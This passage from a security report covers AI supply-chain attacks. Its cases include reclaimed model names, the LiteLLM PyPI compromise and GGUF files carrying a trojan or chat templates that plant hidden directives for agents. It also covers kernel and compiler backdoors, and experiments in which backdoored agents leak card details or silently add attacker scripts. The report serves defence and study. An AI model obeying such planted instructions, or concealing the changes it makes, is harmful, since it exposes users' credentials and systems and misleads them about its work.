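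Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services. Google's Vertex AI marked certain Hugging Face models as verified for deployment even though their authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of those accounts and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When Vertex AI deployed it, they gained access to the container running the model, which had limited reach within Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them the permissions of the machine serving the model and initial access to the customer's environment. They removed the malicious code after both demonstrations.

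The researchers also found thousands of GitHub projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. Some were in default settings, where a user might never see them. After the researchers' report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocking their deployment. This protects Vertex AI customers, but a program that downloads models directly from Hugging Face still depends on its own checks. The article describes only demonstrations and gives no evidence that criminals have used the method.

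### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets an application call many language models through one interface. Some operators run it as a gateway in front of their inference servers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions under the project's real name on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages.

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack campaign to a compromise on 19 March of Trivy, an open-source security scanner that LiteLLM ran automatically when building new releases. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes Trivy as the likely source of the stolen credentials that let the attackers into LiteLLM's publishing process. The security firm Integrity360 identifies the stolen credential as a PyPI token, a secret that lets a program upload packages. With it, the attackers could publish to PyPI without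 changing LiteLLM's public source code.

They uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC, with the malicious code in the gateway file `proxy_server.py`. OSV links to line 130 as evidence. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and added `litellm_init.pth`. Python processes `.pth` files every time it starts, so the malicious code could run even in programs that never used LiteLLM. (These files are unrelated to the PyTorch model files with the same extension.) The code collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that LiteLLM did not own.

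Most victims would have done nothing unusual. Running `pip install litellm` without a version number installed the newest release, as did installing another package that depended on LiteLLM without fixing its version. The official LiteLLM Docker image was unaffected because its build used fixed versions of its dependencies.

A mistake in the malware led to its discovery. According to Integrity360, the `.pth` file started processes that multiplied uncontrollably and crashed a computer at FutureSearch, whose researchers identified the attack at 11:48 UTC.

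LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, which would mean that PyPI blocked them roughly half an hour before the discovery at FutureSearch. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* estimates about three hours, which fits that timeline better. LiteLLM itself advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC to check their systems. At about 3.4 million downloads a day, the package would have been downloaded about 94,000 times in 40 minutes or 425,000 times in three hours. The number of infected machines was probably much lower, since many automated systems request a fixed version or download the same package repeatedly.

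Inspecting models would not have revealed this attack, and switching to safetensors would not have prevented it. A sandbox would have helped only partly. It can't hide credentials from malicious code inside the gateway, because the gateway needs them for the services it calls, but it could block connections to unfamiliar addresses such as the one the attackers used.

### Hashes and pinned commits

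A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. A user who has recorded the hash $h$ of a trusted file can accept a later download $f$ only if

$$\text{SHA-256}(f) = h$$

Changing a single weight gives the file an entirely different hash. An attacker trying to make a different file with the same hash would need about $2^{256}$ attempts, or roughly $10^{77}$, more than any computer could complete.

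A matching hash shows that the download is identical to the file someone hashed earlier, but not whether that file was safe. The hash also has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control, because an impostor can post a correct hash of its own malware on the download page.

Pinning means specifying an exact version instead of taking the latest one. A line such as `litellm==1.82.6` in a requirements list would have kept out the malicious releases. Python's installer, pip, can also require a hash for each package and use it to detect a replaced file even when the version number is unchanged. Every indirect dependency needs its own pin, because one unpinned package can bring in the newest version of another.

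A user can pin a model to a fixed version by passing a commit hash to Transformers through the `revision` argument. Git, the version-control system behind Hugging Face repositories, calculates this hash from the repository's contents and history. Large weight files are kept outside ordinary Git storage, but the commit includes a small pointer file for each one that contains its SHA-256 hash. A branch name such as `main` doesn't fix the version, because the owner can move the branch to a new commit at any time.

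Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning downloads to a commit hash as a defence against reclaimed names. An attacker who registers DentalAI can copy the model's name but does not have a commit with the old hash unless they re-upload the original contents and history. The download therefore either fails or delivers the original files. For sensitive uses, the researchers also recommend storing a checked copy privately, which would let a company keep using a model after its owner deletes the account.

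A copy of the hash stored elsewhere is useful even when the hub's owner is honest, because someone might break into the hub. Hugging Face suffered a break-in in July 2026, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted applications). SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* adds that the company had also verified that its container images and published packages were clean. These findings are reassuring, but they cover only what the investigators could examine. Dubach makes the same point about the company's later statements in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Users who had recorded hashes before July could check their own models without relying on the investigation.

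Pinning is less useful when the pinned version is already malicious. A user who pinned the Privacy Filter impostor would always get the same `loader.py`, but the attacker could still change the command on JSON Keeper. Pinning can also leave malware in place but prevent its activation. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a model whose publisher hid malware in the file and, in a later update, added the means to activate it.

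Pinning a version blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates. Someone who stayed on Transformers 5.2.0 would have avoided any malicious later release but kept the configuration vulnerability that version 5.3.0 fixed. For routine updates, a short delay before installing new releases is a reasonable compromise. A one-day delay would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM packages, which PyPI removed within hours.

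### Signatures

A hash identifies a file but not its publisher. Digital signatures add this link with a pair of mathematically related keys. The publisher keeps the private key $sk$ secret and uses it to sign the file's hash:

$$s = \text{Sign}(sk, H(f))$$

Anyone with the matching public key $pk$ can then check whether $\text{Verify}(pk, H(f), s)$ returns true. If it does, someone with access to the private key signed exactly this file. A valid signature doesn't prove that the signer examined the file, or that they hadn't stolen the key.

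The public key also needs a trustworthy source. Since version 1.83.0-nightly, LiteLLM has signed its Docker images with cosign, a tool from the open-source Sigstore project. LiteLLM recommends taking the public key from a specific Git commit. Users can instead take it from a release tag, a readable label such as a version number, but they then rely on GitHub's protection rules to stop anyone from moving the tag. The signatures cover Docker images, whereas the March attack used PyPI packages.

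Publishers can lose private keys or leave them where attackers find them. Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, and receives a certificate valid for a few minutes. A temporary key signs the file, and a public log records the signature. Users then check that the signature came from a particular account or automated build process. Publishers can search the log for signatures they did not make, but an attacker who controls the account can still sign files until somebody notices.

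OpenSSF Model Signing applies these methods to machine-learning models. The tool, from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation, calculates a hash for each file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. A model needs many files to run, and if the publisher signed only the weights, an attacker could replace the chat template or a loading script without invalidating the signature.

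Criminals exploited a similar gap in ordinary software. Help Net Security's *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes archives that contained genuine programs signed by OpenAI or Anthropic. The attackers had placed a malicious library beside each program, which loaded it at startup. The program's signature remained valid even though the attack ended by installing a cryptocurrency miner. Check Point, the security firm that found the campaign, saw no sign that attackers had broken into OpenAI or Anthropic.

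When someone converts a safetensors model to GGUF, the new file has different bytes and therefore a different hash, so the laboratory's signature doesn't cover it. The person who made the conversion can sign the new file, but users then have to trust that person as well as the laboratory.

### Build attestations and bills of materials

After the attack, LiteLLM compared its earlier releases with the source code in its public Git repository. The contents of all 20 PyPI releases it listed matched the corresponding commits. The same comparison would have exposed versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, because their malicious code was never in the repository.

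A build attestation automates part of this comparison. It is a build service's signed statement that a certain process produced a file with a certain hash from a certain commit. PyPI has accepted attestations since 2024. The attackers who used a stolen token to upload LiteLLM packages bypassed the project's official build process, so the upload alone could not have given them a genuine attestation from it. An installer that required one would have rejected the packages, but an installer that treats attestations as optional does not provide this protection.

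Attackers who control the build process can defeat this check. The build service would correctly record that it had produced the file, even if they had added malicious code during the build. This matters for LiteLLM because Trivy ran inside its build pipeline. The attackers uploaded the malicious packages directly, but with enough access to the pipeline they might have produced ones with valid attestations.

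A sceptical user can sometimes check software by rebuilding it from the same commit and comparing the results. Most users cannot afford to retrain a large model, and small differences in the order of calculations can produce different weights. An attestation for a model can name the training code, starting checkpoint and data hashes, but outsiders usually have to trust the publisher that the training used them.

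A bill of materials lists the components of a product, usually with their versions and sometimes their hashes. For an inference server, it might include PyTorch, LiteLLM and all the packages they depend on. The list is mainly useful after someone discovers a bad version of a component and an organisation needs to know where it installed that version. LiteLLM's notice includes scripts that download build logs from GitHub or GitLab and search them for the two compromised versions. An organisation with complete, current bills of materials could search those instead.

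Some bills of materials also cover models, naming the base model and training datasets. Their accuracy depends on the publisher. An attacker could omit a malicious component, and an honest publisher might not know everything in a dataset collected from the web.

### Four attacks compared

The table applies each check to a copied name, a reclaimed name, a hijacked maintainer account, and a model whose publisher did not know the training data was poisoned.

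| Check | Copied name | Reclaimed name | Hijacked account | Poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or pinned commit | Passes if the user took the hash from the impostor | Blocks the new files if the user pinned the original | Blocks the new release until the user updates the pin | Passes |
| Signature | Fails only if the user requires the real publisher's identity | Fails if the user requires the original signer | Fails unless the attacker can also sign | Passes |
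| Build attestation | Fails only if the user requires the real publisher's build process | Fails if the user requires the original build process | Fails unless the attacker controls the build | Passes |
| Bill of materials | May accurately list the impostor's files | Helps find programs that use the old name | Helps find affected installations | May help trace the data or derived models |

Copied names are the hardest of the three impersonation attacks to stop with cryptography. The owner of `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` could have signed every file, and the valid signatures would have identified the owner of the Open-OSS account, whom victims had already mistaken for OpenAI. Checking signatures helps only if the software refuses every signer except OpenAI, or if the user follows a link from OpenAI's website to the correct repository.

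A reclaimed name is easier to detect because the user has dealt with the original owner before. Registering the name DentalAI on Hugging Face does not give an attacker DentalAI's old signing key. Sigstore identities need more care because they can also lapse. If DentalAI signed with an email address and later let its domain expire, an attacker who bought the domain might be able to receive mail at that address and sign as DentalAI.

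The damage from a hijacked account depends on what the attacker stole. Someone with a stolen PyPI token can upload a package, but can't sign it with the project's key if that key is stored elsewhere. If the project keeps the key in the same build pipeline as the token, one break-in may expose both. Publishers can reduce this risk by signing releases outside the build pipeline, and users can reduce theirs by waiting before they install a new release.

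None of these checks can detect poisoned training, because nobody has tampered with the finished file. A laboratory that had unknowingly produced the date-triggered coding assistant could publish it with correct hashes, a valid signature and an accurate attestation. Users could be confident that the file came from the laboratory and had not changed since, but the assistant would still write insecure code when the date appeared. Users therefore need separate evidence about the model's behaviour.

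Once somebody discovers the trigger, the laboratory can publish the hash of the poisoned checkpoint so that users can find and remove exact copies. Fine-tuned and converted versions have different hashes, so users can't find them this way. If their publishers recorded the base model in a bill of materials or a model card, users can at least tell which versions to test.

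## Malware and hidden instructions in GGUF files: the Mir2k and timdedid models

People who run a language model on their own computer usually use a quantised copy, whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits to save memory. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that about 89.5% of the quantised models on Hugging Face were GGUF files. Laboratories typically publish full-precision weights instead, so many GGUF files come from volunteers.

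On 26 November 2026, a security researcher who writes as Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for a project called Malspark. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these repositories held GGUF files. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. Mir2k hid a Windows program in its files, and timdedid hid instructions for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a command line. Neither attack needed a pickle file, a flaw in the loader or a change to the weights.

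### What the scan found and what others confirmed

Hugging Face had counted 2,428 downloads of the five models by 27 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives 1,488 and 458 for Mir2k's two models and 482 for timdedid's three. Düzgün's article has "2400+ Victims" in its title, although Düzgün explains in the text that the hub counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many computers were infected. The number is probably much smaller than the download count, because loading the models is not enough to start either attack, and Mir2k's files had no instruction to launch the hidden program until 26 November.

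Five models in 226,310 repositories is about one in 45,000, but a scan can find only what its author looked for. *Canary*, a self-published audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, reports 24 malicious templates and no false positives. Its count may be higher because its definition is broader and includes templates that suppress content or react to what the user typed. Both counts depend on what their authors judged to be malicious.

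The analysis of the malware comes from Düzgün alone, and the news reports mostly repeat it. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, adds one independent check. It found that a timdedid model file in Ollama's public model library had the same SHA-256 hash as a malicious file in Düzgün's report. This confirms that the file had spread to another platform, where the model's page showed 173 downloads, but the check did not examine what the file does.

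Reports differ on whether the models are still available, mainly because they describe different days. Düzgün found all five online on 27 November. Faisal wrote the next day that Hugging Face had disabled them for breaching its content policy, but quoted no statement from the company. KIberblick queried the hub on 29 November and also found all five disabled, though the Ollama copy was still available. Faisal reports 2,807 downloads by 28 November. Some of the 379 additional downloads may have come from researchers examining the files.

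### Where a GGUF file can hide data

A GGUF file begins with a header that identifies the format and gives the number of tensors and metadata entries. The metadata follows, with the model's settings, its tokenizer and usually a chat template. A table then gives the type, shape and position of every tensor. After some padding, the weights fill the rest of the file.

Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the parts of the file that the header and table point to. Anything after the last tensor has no effect on the model and produces no warning. A checker can calculate how many extra bytes there are:

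$$\text{extra} = F - \left(D + \max_i\,(o_i + s_i)\right)$$

Here $F$ is the size of the file, $D$ is the position where the weights begin, $o_i$ is the distance from $D$ to tensor $i$, and $s_i$ is that tensor's size. A result of several million bytes means someone has added data to the file. The safetensors loader makes a similar check and rejects any file whose tensors do not fill it exactly.

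Attackers can also hide instructions in the chat template, which is written in a language called Jinja2. The template can add sentences to the model's input that never appear in the chat window.

Templates once posed a more direct danger because Jinja2 can run Python code unless the program using it prevents this. JFrog describes how a malicious GGUF file could exploit this in llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp. Version 0.2.72 of llama-cpp-python fixed the flaw in 2024. Programs written in C++ use a restricted template engine that does not run Python. Templates can still add text despite these protections, since that is their purpose.

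### Mir2k: a hidden program and a late change of template

Mir2k was a new account that created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected laboratories to release, such as `Qwen4-27B`. Mir2k uploaded working models to the other two on 22 and 24 November and advertised both as "uncensored", meaning altered to refuse fewer requests.

Mir2k added ollie, a Windows trojan that gives an attacker remote control of the computer, to the end of each file. The trojan was 11.47 MB, small enough to go unnoticed in a file of several gigabytes. In Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B, Mir2k added about half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would find nothing. In the other model, Inkling-2-Mini, Mir2k compressed the trojan, which removed the byte patterns that scanners use to recognise a program.

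Both models had clean templates at first, and anyone who tested them would have seen an ordinary chat model. Düzgün analysed the early files and found that they already contained the trojan, although 黃 reported in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that they were completely clean. People who downloaded either model before 26 November therefore have the trojan on their computers, even though nothing in their copy launches it.

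On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart. The new templates added a hidden system message in French instructing the model to begin every answer with a particular line of PowerShell. If the user copied that line into PowerShell, it extracted the trojan from the end of the model file, saved it as a separate program and started it. The first version of the line looked for the model in a fixed place in the Downloads folder. The second searched the user's whole profile and chose the largest GGUF file, so it would presumably have failed if the user had a larger model from another source.

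The attack was easy to notice because the same command appeared at the top of every answer. But a user might have mistaken the command for a necessary technical step, and an agent with permission to run commands might have run it without asking.

Ollie could record keystrokes, take screenshots and use the webcam. It stole passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, but could not read those protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It also targeted the cryptocurrency wallets Phantom and MetaMask, and mined the cryptocurrency Monero when the computer was idle. A scheduled task restarted it every ten minutes.

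Ending the ollie process by hand crashes Windows, because ollie marks itself as critical to the system. KIberblick advises victims to save any evidence before reinstalling the system. The trojan leaves a file at `%TEMP%\d.exe` and a folder at `%APPDATA%\ollie`, but their absence does not prove the computer is clean.

### timdedid: instructions for agents

The timdedid account published three identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights on 21 and 22 November and promoted them to people who work in security. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the files' template added a fake system directive for any agent with a PowerShell tool to download a script from a compromised website and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The model files themselves contained no hidden program.

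The phrase is so common that most users would soon have typed it. This made the attack likely to reach its targets, but also likely to activate when somebody tested the model. Even then, the script would have run only if the model followed the directive and the agent had permission to run the command. Someone who used the model only for conversation might have seen a strange answer, but the script would not have run.

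### A trigger without a weight backdoor

Fogel and colleagues describe this kind of template with a rule much like the one for a backdoored model. Let $m$ be the conversation, $m_u$ the user's latest message, $\tau$ the trigger phrase and $\pi$ the hidden instruction. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the original template, the altered template $\mathcal{T}'$ produces

$$\mathcal{T}'(m) = \begin{cases} \text{prepend}(\pi, \mathcal{T}(m)) & \text{if } m_u \text{ contains } \tau \\ \mathcal{T}(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

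Unless the phrase is present, the model receives exactly the same text as from the original template. Tests that don't include the phrase therefore can't detect the hidden instruction, as with a weight backdoor. When a message does contain the phrase, the template puts the instruction before everything else, including the service operator's system prompt. A filter that checks the user's message won't find the instruction, because the message contains only an ordinary phrase.

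Unlike a weight backdoor, this rule is in plain text, so an analyst can extract the template and read the trigger phrase and instruction. The weights do not change, so the model behaves normally with its original template. Mir2k's armed template had no trigger phrase and added its message to every conversation.

### How reliably models follow hidden instructions

In July 2025, *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025), from the security firm Pillar Security, described poisoned GGUF templates, giving attackers a published example to follow. Pillar had reported the problem to Hugging Face in June. Hugging Face decided within a week that it was not a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

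Fogel and colleagues later measured how well such templates work on 18 models from seven families. They tested clean and altered templates, each with and without a trigger in the prompt, using 500 factual questions for each combination. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. When the altered template and the trigger were both present, average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. With only one of them, it changed by less than two percentage points on average. The errors were often hard to notice. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, answered that Nikola Tesla moved to the United States in 1881 instead of 1884.

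| Model | Accuracy with the clean template | Accuracy with the altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8% | 4.4% |

Larger models in the Llama and Qwen2.5 families gave fewer correct answers under attack. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit, but say they have not established a causal link. Qwen3-4B was the main exception and still answered about two thirds of the questions correctly.

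In another experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to include a link chosen by the attacker. Models included it in about 90% of triggered answers when the link was visible, 81% when it was inside an HTML comment, and 67% when it was encoded, but never without the trigger.

The team also tested three of the 18 models on the inference engines llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates on the other three engines differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. The similar results are unsurprising, since each engine ran the same template and passed the same text to the model.

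The attack worked less consistently on agents. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, it succeeded in 60.9% of triggered runs with Mistral-8B and 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B, but only 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. When the attack failed on Qwen3-8B, the model usually focused on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning. The timdedid models were much smaller members of the Qwen3 family, so their attack may often have failed too, but the experiments did not include those models or their instructions.

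Existing defences for agents did little to stop the attack. Most target malicious text in emails, web pages or tool outputs, while an altered template puts its instruction in the system prompt. On the Agent Security Bench benchmark, the attack succeeded in 83.0% of triggered runs with Mistral-8B. Two defences that rearrange or mark off outside text lowered this only to 82.0% and 78.7%. Another, which adds a warning to the prompt, lowered it to 36.2%, but the agent could no longer complete any legitimate tasks.

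Two demonstrations used complete agents. In the first, Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, shopped at a mock store using a model whose template reacted to the words "Card Number" and "CVV" on a checkout page. In all four triggered trials, it sent the test card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In the second, OpenHands, a coding agent, built a web application. When the researchers asked it to "make it production ready", it added a line that loaded an attacker's script and did not mention this in its summary of the changes. The demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but the researchers ran only five triggered trials with OpenHands, too few to estimate reliably how often the attacks would succeed.

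### What antivirus, template comparison and rebuilding catch

| Check | Program after the last tensor | Altered chat template | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus scan of the model file | Missed both Mir2k files | Missed | Not designed to find it |
| Comparison with the original template | Misses | Finds the added lines | Misses |
| Clean rebuild of the file | Removes | Removes | Leaves it in place |

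ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus engines and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. The files' size may be one reason. KIberblick, citing Hugging Face's documentation, says the hub's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. Mir2k's Huihui model has about nine billion weights, which would take up 2.25 GB even at two bits each, so the scan probably skipped it.

Altered templates contain no malware for an antivirus program to recognise. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned GGUF models to Hugging Face, recorded a completed scan of one that showed no warnings, and then removed the models. Antivirus software on a victim's computer could still detect ollie when the PowerShell line saves it as an ordinary program, and Düzgün's report includes a hash that security firms can use to recognise that version.

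Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the template from a GGUF file and compares it with the original developer's version. It shows every line that differs, which helps because a backdoor can take fewer than ten lines in a template of several hundred. The tool would have exposed timdedid's template and Mir2k's later ones, but not Mir2k's original uploads, because their templates were clean and the trojan was elsewhere in the file.

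The comparison also flags harmless changes, such as a company's own system prompt. Fogel and colleagues expect too many false alarms for the method to be practical on a whole hub, though they did not measure the rate. The task seems manageable, however, because they report only 3,130 distinct templates among the more than 1.8 million GGUF files that Hugging Face hosted in April 2026. Reviewers could examine each template once and then check only new ones.

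Fogel and colleagues also propose an automatic scanner that looks for templates that combine a loop through the messages, a test for a phrase in the user's text, and an added system instruction. The scanner should catch timdedid's template, unless the attacker disguised the phrase. It would probably miss Mir2k's template, which did not test for a phrase.

Düzgün's tool, GGUF Radar, checks the template and the bytes after the last tensor without running the model. According to 黃, it can inspect a file on the hub without downloading all of it. The tool was two days old when KIberblick wrote about it. KIberblick had not tested it, and recommended reading the code first and running it in isolation.

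GGUF Radar can also rebuild a file, keeping the weights but leaving out the extra bytes and the malicious template. If only the template is a concern, llama.cpp users can more simply tell the program to use a separate, reviewed template instead of the one in the file. Doing so stops the hidden instructions but leaves any trojan on the disk. Neither method cleans a computer on which the trojan has already run.

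Because a rebuild copies the weights exactly, it also copies anything an attacker has put in them. That would include malware hidden in the weights' low bits, as in *EvilModel*, a 2021 study that Düzgün cites. Changing these bits affects each weight so little that the model can keep working normally. Like ollie, the hidden malware would need another program to extract and start it.

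## Custom kernels, compilers and format conversion

Rebuilding a GGUF file preserves its weights exactly, but the same weights can produce different outputs on different software. A converter may round the weights to save memory, a compiler may rearrange the calculations, and compiled kernels carry them out. An attacker can use any of these steps to add or activate a backdoor, and tests on the publisher's uploaded files may miss it.

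### What a kernel package contains

PyTorch's general routines run on many kinds of hardware, but a specialist can often write a faster version of one operation, such as attention, for a particular graphics processor. This faster version is called a custom kernel. Hugging Face's *Loading kernels* explains that setting `use_kernels=True` makes the Transformers library replace supported PyTorch operations with custom kernels. Each compiled kernel works only with certain versions of PyTorch, certain hardware and a certain operating system. Hugging Face's *Why kernels?* describes a tool that builds a kernel for many such combinations, so users can download a compiled copy. Pluto Security found that weekly downloads of the `kernels` package, which fetches these copies, grew from about 30,000 to 270,000 in the six months to March 2026.

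Hugging Face's *Kernel requirements* requires a package to have a `build` folder with one subfolder for each combination of software versions and platform. For example, `torch26-cxx98-cu118-x86_64-linux` is for PyTorch 2.6 and version 11.8 of CUDA, NVIDIA's toolkit for programming graphics processors, on 64-bit Linux. Each subfolder contains an `__init__.py` file, a `metadata.json` file with the kernel's name and version, and usually a native module, which is a compiled library. The library contains the code for the graphics processor and ordinary machine code that prepares the data and starts the calculation.

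A kernel is as dangerous as any other program because its ordinary machine code runs on the main processor, inside the process that loaded it and with that process's permissions. In an inference server, that process handles users' prompts and may hold passwords for other services. Hugging Face allows a kernel's Python files to import only the standard library, PyTorch, the kernel's own files and a few approved packages. This rule keeps kernels portable but adds little security, because Python's standard library can start programs and open network connections.

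### How Hugging Face distributes kernels

A program requests a kernel by calling `get_kernel()`. According to Hugging Face's *Kernels API Reference*, the function downloads the package if the computer doesn't already have a copy, then imports it. The caller must specify a version or a revision. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* explains that `version=1` fetches the latest build from a branch called `v1`, so the same version number can return different files over time. Users who want the same file every time can give a commit hash as the revision or use a lock file.

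Hugging Face protects users mainly by limiting who can publish kernels. Its July announcement, *🤗 Kernels* (2026), says that accounts must apply for permission to publish and that the company considers each request individually. By default, the library loads kernels only from "trusted publishers", organisations that the community trusts to act in good faith. Users can load kernels from other publishers by setting `trust_remote_code=True`.

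Transformers has had a similar rule since version 5.3.0, which fixed the vulnerability that let a configuration file choose a kernel. It asks for the same consent before loading any kernel from outside Hugging Face's `kernels-community` organisation. That version also blocks two dangerous fields in `config.json`. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, because developers might add another dangerous field and forget to block it. The consent rule makes such a mistake less serious, since using the new field to load an outside kernel would still require the user's permission.

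Many users had no way of knowing that the update was urgent. The release notes mentioned an unspecified security vulnerability among routine kernel fixes. The public record, OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), appeared 81 days after the release and rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10.

Limiting who can publish does not help if an attacker takes over a trusted publisher's account. Signatures could help, but in July 2026 the `kernels` library did not check them when it loaded a kernel, because Hugging Face wanted to test the feature further. Users could check them with a separate command, `kernels verify-signature`. In the sample output in Hugging Face's *kernels verify-signature*, the `relu` kernel passes, but `flash-attn2` has no signature. A missing signature is weak evidence of tampering, since many builds are older than the signing system.

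Triton, a language for writing kernels, can compile them while the model is running, for the hardware it finds. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) describes a system that normally aborts the run if a compiled kernel's signature doesn't match. The system cannot sign kernels as Triton creates them. Triton records each file's location in an index, and moving the files to their final location requires rewriting the index, which would invalidate its signature. Operators therefore have to generate the kernels in advance, for example in a small trial run.

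### Malware, memory errors and triggers in kernels

Malware in a kernel can run as soon as a program imports the kernel. In Pluto Security's demonstration, the kernel's `__init__.py` file read cloud credentials and a private login key, then contacted an outside server, while the model loaded normally. An attacker could put the same commands in the native library, where they would be harder to find. A sandbox can limit the damage.

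Memory errors can happen without an attacker. Hugging Face used to build a copy of libstdc++, a standard library for C++, into each kernel, while PyTorch loaded its own copy. When a kernel used certain functions, such as those for matching text patterns, the two copies could corrupt each other's data and crash the program. Hugging Face, which reported crashes but no attacks, fixed this by making kernels share one copy.

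A kernel can also contain a backdoor that affects only the model's answers. Let $r(x)$ be the correct result for input $x$, and let $S$ be the set of inputs that contain the attacker's pattern. The altered kernel computes

$$k(x) = \begin{cases} r(x) + d(x) & \text{if } x \in S \\ r(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $d(x)$ is a change that steers the model towards the attacker's answer. The weights can be entirely clean. Retraining them would not remove the backdoor, which could affect every model that uses the kernel, but replacing the kernel would. A sandbox offers no more protection than it does against a weight backdoor.

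Such a kernel is harder to write than a malicious chat template. A template works with the user's text, while most kernels receive numbers computed inside the network, where a phrase has no simple representation. A compiler is a more convenient place for an attack because it processes the whole model, including the part that receives the input.

### ImpNet: a malicious compiler

A deep-learning compiler translates a model's computation graph, the complete plan of its operations, into fast code for particular hardware. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *ImpNet* that a malicious compiler could insert a backdoor that is absent from the training data, the weights and the model's source code. They modified TVM, a popular open-source compiler, so that it added operations that check the input for a pattern of repetition.

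The attacker chooses a sequence of ones and zeros, $s_1, \dots, s_M$, called a mask. The trigger is present if some stretch of the input, starting after position $\Delta$, contains an element $A$ in exactly the places where the mask has a one:

$$x_{i+\Delta} = A \iff s_i = 1, \qquad i = 1, \dots, M$$

With the mask 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the trigger is any five words in which the first, fourth and fifth are the same and the other two are different from them. In one demonstration, a harmful-content classifier flagged a text about blowing up buses and trains, but passed a similar text in which the word "and" was repeated at the right intervals. Attackers can also use blank braille characters, which look like spaces in many typefaces.

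A five-word pattern would often appear by accident. Clifford and colleagues used a text trigger with 22 bits of entropy, a measure of how hard the trigger is to guess, and did not find it anywhere in Wikipedia. Their image trigger had 300 bits. In their experiments, the attack succeeded every time and did not affect inputs without the trigger.

They argue that a defender who knows the style of trigger still could not find it by searching. This is true of the image trigger, which has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possibilities. But a 22-bit trigger has only about 4.2 million, and a determined defender could try them all on a small classifier.

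The attack requires control of the compiler. An attacker could distribute an altered copy, or persuade the maintainers of a real compiler to accept malicious code disguised as support for new hardware. They could also publish a model they had already compiled. Retraining the model does not help if the user then compiles the new weights with the same compiler.

### A backdoor activated by an honest compiler

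*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that works with official, unmodified compilers. The attacker uploads a model whose backdoor trigger has no effect until the victim compiles the model.

The attack depends on rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. Compilers reorder and combine operations to save time. Chen and colleagues give this example:

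$$\frac{(0.1x + 0.3) - 0.1}{\sqrt{1.0}} \;\rightarrow\; 0.1x + 0.2$$

The two formulas are algebraically equal, but a computer may round them differently. The team compared three image models before and after compilation, using three compilers on two kinds of processor. The outputs always differed, and the largest absolute difference in each setting was between about one trillionth and one millionth. No prediction changed for any of the 100 images tested per setting.

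To turn such a small difference into a different answer, the attacker splits the model at its first activation layer, where each neuron passes on positive numbers and blocks negative ones. The attacker designs a trigger, which in these tests is a small patch in the corner of an image, to produce unusually high values just before this layer. Suppose one of those values is 0.7000001 in the original model and 0.7000005 after compilation. The attacker adjusts the model's weights to subtract a threshold of 0.7000003. The neuron then blocks the original value, which is now negative, but passes on the compiled value, which is still positive. The attacker trains the rest of the model to give a chosen label when this signal arrives and the correct label otherwise.

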